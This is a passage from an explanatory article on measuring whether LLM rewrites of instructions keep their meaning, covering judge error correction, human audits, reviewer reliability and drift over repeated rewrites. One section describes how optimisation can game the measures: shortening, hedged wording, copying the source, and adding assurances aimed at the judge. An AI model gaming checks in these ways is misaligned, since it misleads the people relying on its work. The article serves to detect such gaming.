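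Suppose the judge passes 294 of the 300 faithful texts (98%) and 234 of the 300 altered ones (78%). This false approval rate is similar to those of two judges in Kaliutau's audit. The field comparison passes 60 of the altered texts, and 51 of those also pass the judge. If the two measures' errors were unrelated, about 47 would pass both, so the measures seem to fail for mostly different reasons.

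### Correcting for false approvals

The judge passes 95% of the 10,000 rewrites. Let F be its pass rate for faithful texts, A its pass rate for altered texts, P its pass rate for the whole batch and x the share of the batch that is altered. Then

P = (1 − x)F + xA

and solving for x gives

x = (F − P) ÷ (F − A) = (0.98 − 0.95) ÷ (0.98 − 0.78) = 15%

So the batch probably contains about 1,500 altered instructions, not 500.

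| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 8,330 | 170 | 8,500 |
| Altered | 1,170 | 330 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Reading all 500 rejected texts would find only 330 of the altered ones. The other 1,170 would remain among the texts that passed, making up 12% of them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests, and explain how to calculate its uncertainty. If the company tested m₁ faithful and m₀ altered texts and the batch contains n, the standard error of x is

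√[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − x)² × F(1 − F)/m₁ + x² × A(1 − A)/m₀] ÷ (F − A)

The standard error here is about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 7% to 23%. The interval is wide because dividing by F − A, which is only 0.20, multiplies every error by five. If the true pass rate for faithful texts were 97%, the estimate would be 10.5%, and at 99% it would be 19%. A better judge would help far more than a few hundred extra test texts. If the judge still passed 98% of faithful texts but only 5% of altered ones, the same 600 texts would give an interval of less than 2 points either side.

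Using a judge to compare two rewriters is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at separating right from wrong answers for the first model (F − A was 0.09) than for the second (0.38). The company would therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each rewriter.

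The correction also assumes that the judge passes real drift as often as it passes planted edits. Planted edits can be easier to catch than real drift if they are blatant, or harder if they are designed to be subtle. If real alterations passed 88% of the time, the estimate would double to 30%, and if they passed 58% of the time, it would fall to 7.5%. Half the test texts are altered and far fewer of the real ones are, but this doesn't affect the correction because the formula uses separate pass rates for altered and unaltered texts.

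Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested compaction methods, though it was in what survived rather than in what a judge detected. One method, which keeps only the last five turns of a conversation, preserved at most 0.4% of the constraints the researchers had planted but 17.5% of those that occurred naturally. The agents had sometimes repeated the natural constraints as they worked, so these were more likely to appear in the last five turns.

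### Signs that a measure is being gamed

The held-out judge is most useful when the company changes something. Suppose it first tries the rewriter with one draft per instruction and then with eight. The share of rewrites that match on every field rises from 90% to 98%, while the judge's pass rate falls from 97% to 95%. After the correction, that two-point drop becomes a rise in altered texts from 5% to 15%. A widening gap between the measure used for selection and the held-out one is the clearest warning that selection is exploiting a flaw.

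Other signs are cheap to monitor:

- **Shorter texts.** The tie-break rewards brevity, so the company should compare the length of each rewrite with its source, and look first at those that shrank most.
- **Vaguer wording.** "Old messages" is harder to fault than "messages more than 30 days old". In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), AI agents acting as managers could send reports back to an agent that wrote them. In the three runs that reached a third draft, hedging words rose from between 1.2 and 3.1 per thousand words in the first draft to between 3.6 and 9.4 in the third. A word count can't distinguish justified caution from evasion, so people need to read examples.
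- **Copying.** Laban and colleagues warn that a system trained to make its edits reversible might learn to leave the document unedited, or to attach a copy of the original.
- **Text aimed at the judge**, such as a closing assurance that all conditions still apply.

All of these signs can have innocent causes. Plain English, for instance, is often shorter. The company uses the signs to choose which texts people should read, and those readers determine whether anything is wrong.

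A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with use. If the company repeatedly adjusts the rewriter until the judge's pass rate improves, it is optimising for that pass rate, even if no program ever uses the judge's verdicts. It should use the judge rarely and record each use.

### The human audit

Reviewers now read 300 rewrites chosen at random. They find that 42 (14%) have changed or lost something on the list, and that 30 of these changes are critical. The 95% interval for the share of altered texts is 10% to 18%.

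This interval is about half as wide as the judge's, although the company prepared twice as many texts to test the judge. Lee and colleagues found something similar in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They tested seven judges, and correcting a judge's verdicts never gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts did give a more precise estimate. The company can still use a weak judge to monitor every new version cheaply, but it should take its main estimate from the audit.

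The audit also tests the assumption that the judge passes planted edits about as often as real alterations. The judge had passed 35 of the 42 altered texts (83%), close to the 78% of planted edits it passed. With only 42 texts, the true rates could still differ moderately.

The reviewers then read the 100 rewrites that rank highest on the selection rule, those with every field matching and the greatest reduction in length. They find that 27 are altered, nearly twice the rate in the random sample. Most of the 27 have lost a second exception. The script records only one exception per instruction, so "except those from clients or the legal team" can become "except those from clients" and still get full marks. The tests missed this flaw because none of the planted edits removed a second exception. The company must report this sample separately because it over-represents texts that the selection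 rule favours.

If the reviewers had found nothing wrong in the random sample, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the x for which a clean sample of n texts would have a 5% chance:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x is roughly 3 ÷ n

| Random texts read, with no failures | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
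| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a sample of 300 contained no altered instructions, there could therefore still be about 100 among the 10,000. To permit one failure and still rule out a failure rate above 1%, the company would have to read 473 texts. It must choose the sample size before the audit starts and not keep reading until the result looks acceptable.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Human judgement is also a measurement. *ReproHum* (Arvan and Parde, 2025) repeated a 2021 study in which crowdworkers saw a question and two paraphrases of it, and chose the one that better kept the meaning. The four paraphrasing systems had net scores of 58, −6, −12 and −39 in the original study, and 57, 1, −13 and −45 in the repeat. The ranking was the same and the scores correlated at 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to get with only four systems.

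Individual crowdworkers were less consistent. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.539, which for a choice between two options means that two people agreed roughly 77% of the time. Each system's score rested on 1,800 comparisons, so individual errors largely averaged out. Averaging doesn't help when the company needs a verdict on one instruction, so it should have at least two people read each text separately and a third settle disagreements. The crowdworkers also only compared paraphrases with each other, so a stable ranking doesn't show that even the best system kept the meaning.

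Confident prose may also sway reviewers. Arvan and Parde cite a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, which found that human preference ratings give too little weight to factual accuracy and that assertive writing biases them. Belem and colleagues cite evidence that readers change their beliefs more when a model's answer sounds more confident. A rewrite that turns "may" into "will" could therefore seem clearer and better to a reviewer asked for an overall opinion.

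The company can reduce this risk by having reviewers answer each item on the list from the rewrite alone before comparing it with the source. Kaliutau suggests placing the original wording beside the edited sentence for the comparison. Reviewers shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which texts ranked highest.

Each crowdworker's batch included a paraphrase with a completely different meaning, and the researchers reassigned the batch if the worker missed it. The company can make this check more demanding by planting subtler changes in meaning among the real texts. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted changes, their detection rate is 90%, and finding no failures in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.1% (1.0% ÷ 0.9). Reviewers who wrongly flag 2% of faithful texts would flag about six of 300 even if all were faithful, so someone should recheck every flag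 before the company counts it as a failure.

### Deciding

Before the audit, the company decided to accept the batch only if reviewers found no critical change in 300 random rewrites. They found 30, which suggests about 1,000 critical changes in the whole batch, so the company rejected it.

The company changes the script to record every exception, stops breaking ties by length, and generates new rewrites. The second check needs a new random sample and new planted edits, including some that remove a second exception, because the company has fixed the flaws that the old ones revealed. This time, the reviewers find no critical change in 300 texts.

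The judge couldn't have established this alone, because even if its corrected estimate were 1%, the uncertainty would still be about 8 percentage points. The 1.1% limit from the audit may be good enough for instructions about formatting reports, but not for instructions that let an assistant delete records or make payments, so people should read all of those.

A passed audit is also less convincing the more attempts it took. If the true rate of critical changes stayed at 1%, each audit of 300 would have about a 5% chance of finding none. A company that kept generating new batches until one passed would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if the rewriter had not improved. It should therefore report every failed audit along with the one that passed.

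### Rewriting the same text again and again

A single check covers only one pass. Suppose the company rewrites its instructions every month, each time starting from the latest version, and each pass keeps a given qualifier 98% of the time. If losses are independent and never reversed, the chance that the qualifier survives ten passes is

0.98¹⁰ = 82%

For an instruction with four such qualifiers, the chance that all of them survive is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%.

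Laban and colleagues had 19 models make an edit and then reverse it, ten times in a row, with a different edit each time, and compared the result with the original document. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. If every round trip had lost the same share, only 72% would have remained. About 80% of all losses came from drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, and 38% of Gemini's runs had at least one such drop. An average of 81% can therefore describe a batch in which most documents are nearly intact and some are badly damaged.

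Early results also did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% after two edits, but after twenty they kept 48% and 64%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. The company still needs to test as many passes as it plans to make.

How drift builds up over repeated paraphrases depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), similarity to the original fell at the first paraphrase and then stayed roughly steady for most models. Belem and colleagues found that medical sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the expressed certainty in 20% of them after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. If each pass had independently raised certainty in 20% of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been 67%. In sentences about scientific findings, most of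 the change came at the first pass.

A coarse task may not reveal the decline. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase clinical notes five times. Models trained on the notes predicted hospital readmission about as well after every round but became worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined because a load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, the story had become one in which a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Facts disappeared much more slowly through French than through Thai.

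Mohamed and colleagues report that less random output and tighter prompts reduced the distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word increased changes in certainty. A setting that keeps facts accurate may therefore alter qualifiers, so the company should test for both kinds of error.

The simplest precaution is to rewrite from the original every time, which stops errors from accumulating. Where that isn't possible, Kwon's results support storing qualifiers in labelled fields rather than brackets. Under tight length limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept qualifiers in 30% of cases with labelled fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept them in 56% and 41%. These losses are still far too high for a critical condition, which belongs in a separate list that no model rewrites.

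### Wording the claim

None of the company's results shows that "the rewrites preserve meaning". Each supports something narrower.

| Result | What the company may say |
|---|---|
| 98% of the first batch match on every field | "The program found no difference in the fields it extracts for 98% of rewrites. We chose the drafts by this measure." |
| The judge passes 95% of the first batch | "A model judge approved 95% of rewrites. In tests, it also approved 78% of texts with a known change." |
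| The corrected estimate is 15% | "We estimate that 7% to 23% of rewrites changed a listed item, assuming the judge treats real changes as it treated our planted ones." |
| 42 of 300 random rewrites are altered | "Reviewers found a change in 14% of a random sample, so the rate for the batch is probably between 10% and 18%." |
| 27 of the 100 highest scorers are altered | "A high score on the selection measure is not evidence that a rewrite is faithful." |
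| No critical change in 300 rewrites from the second batch | "Reviewers found no critical change in 300 random rewrites. Allowing for what they miss, the true rate is probably below 1.1%. An earlier batch failed this audit." |

Fiedler recommends reporting whether a judge's score is corrected, how many labelled examples the correction used, what the judge's error rates were, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. If the judge is poor at separating good texts from bad ones, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the formula that gives the most favourable estimate.

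The company should also publish the list, the reviewers' instructions and their individual verdicts. Arvan and Parde cite a review of 177 papers with human evaluations. Only about 13% of those papers gave enough accessible information for others to repeat the work with confidence. Without the list, a reader can't tell whether a verdict of "no critical change" covered the exception for clients.
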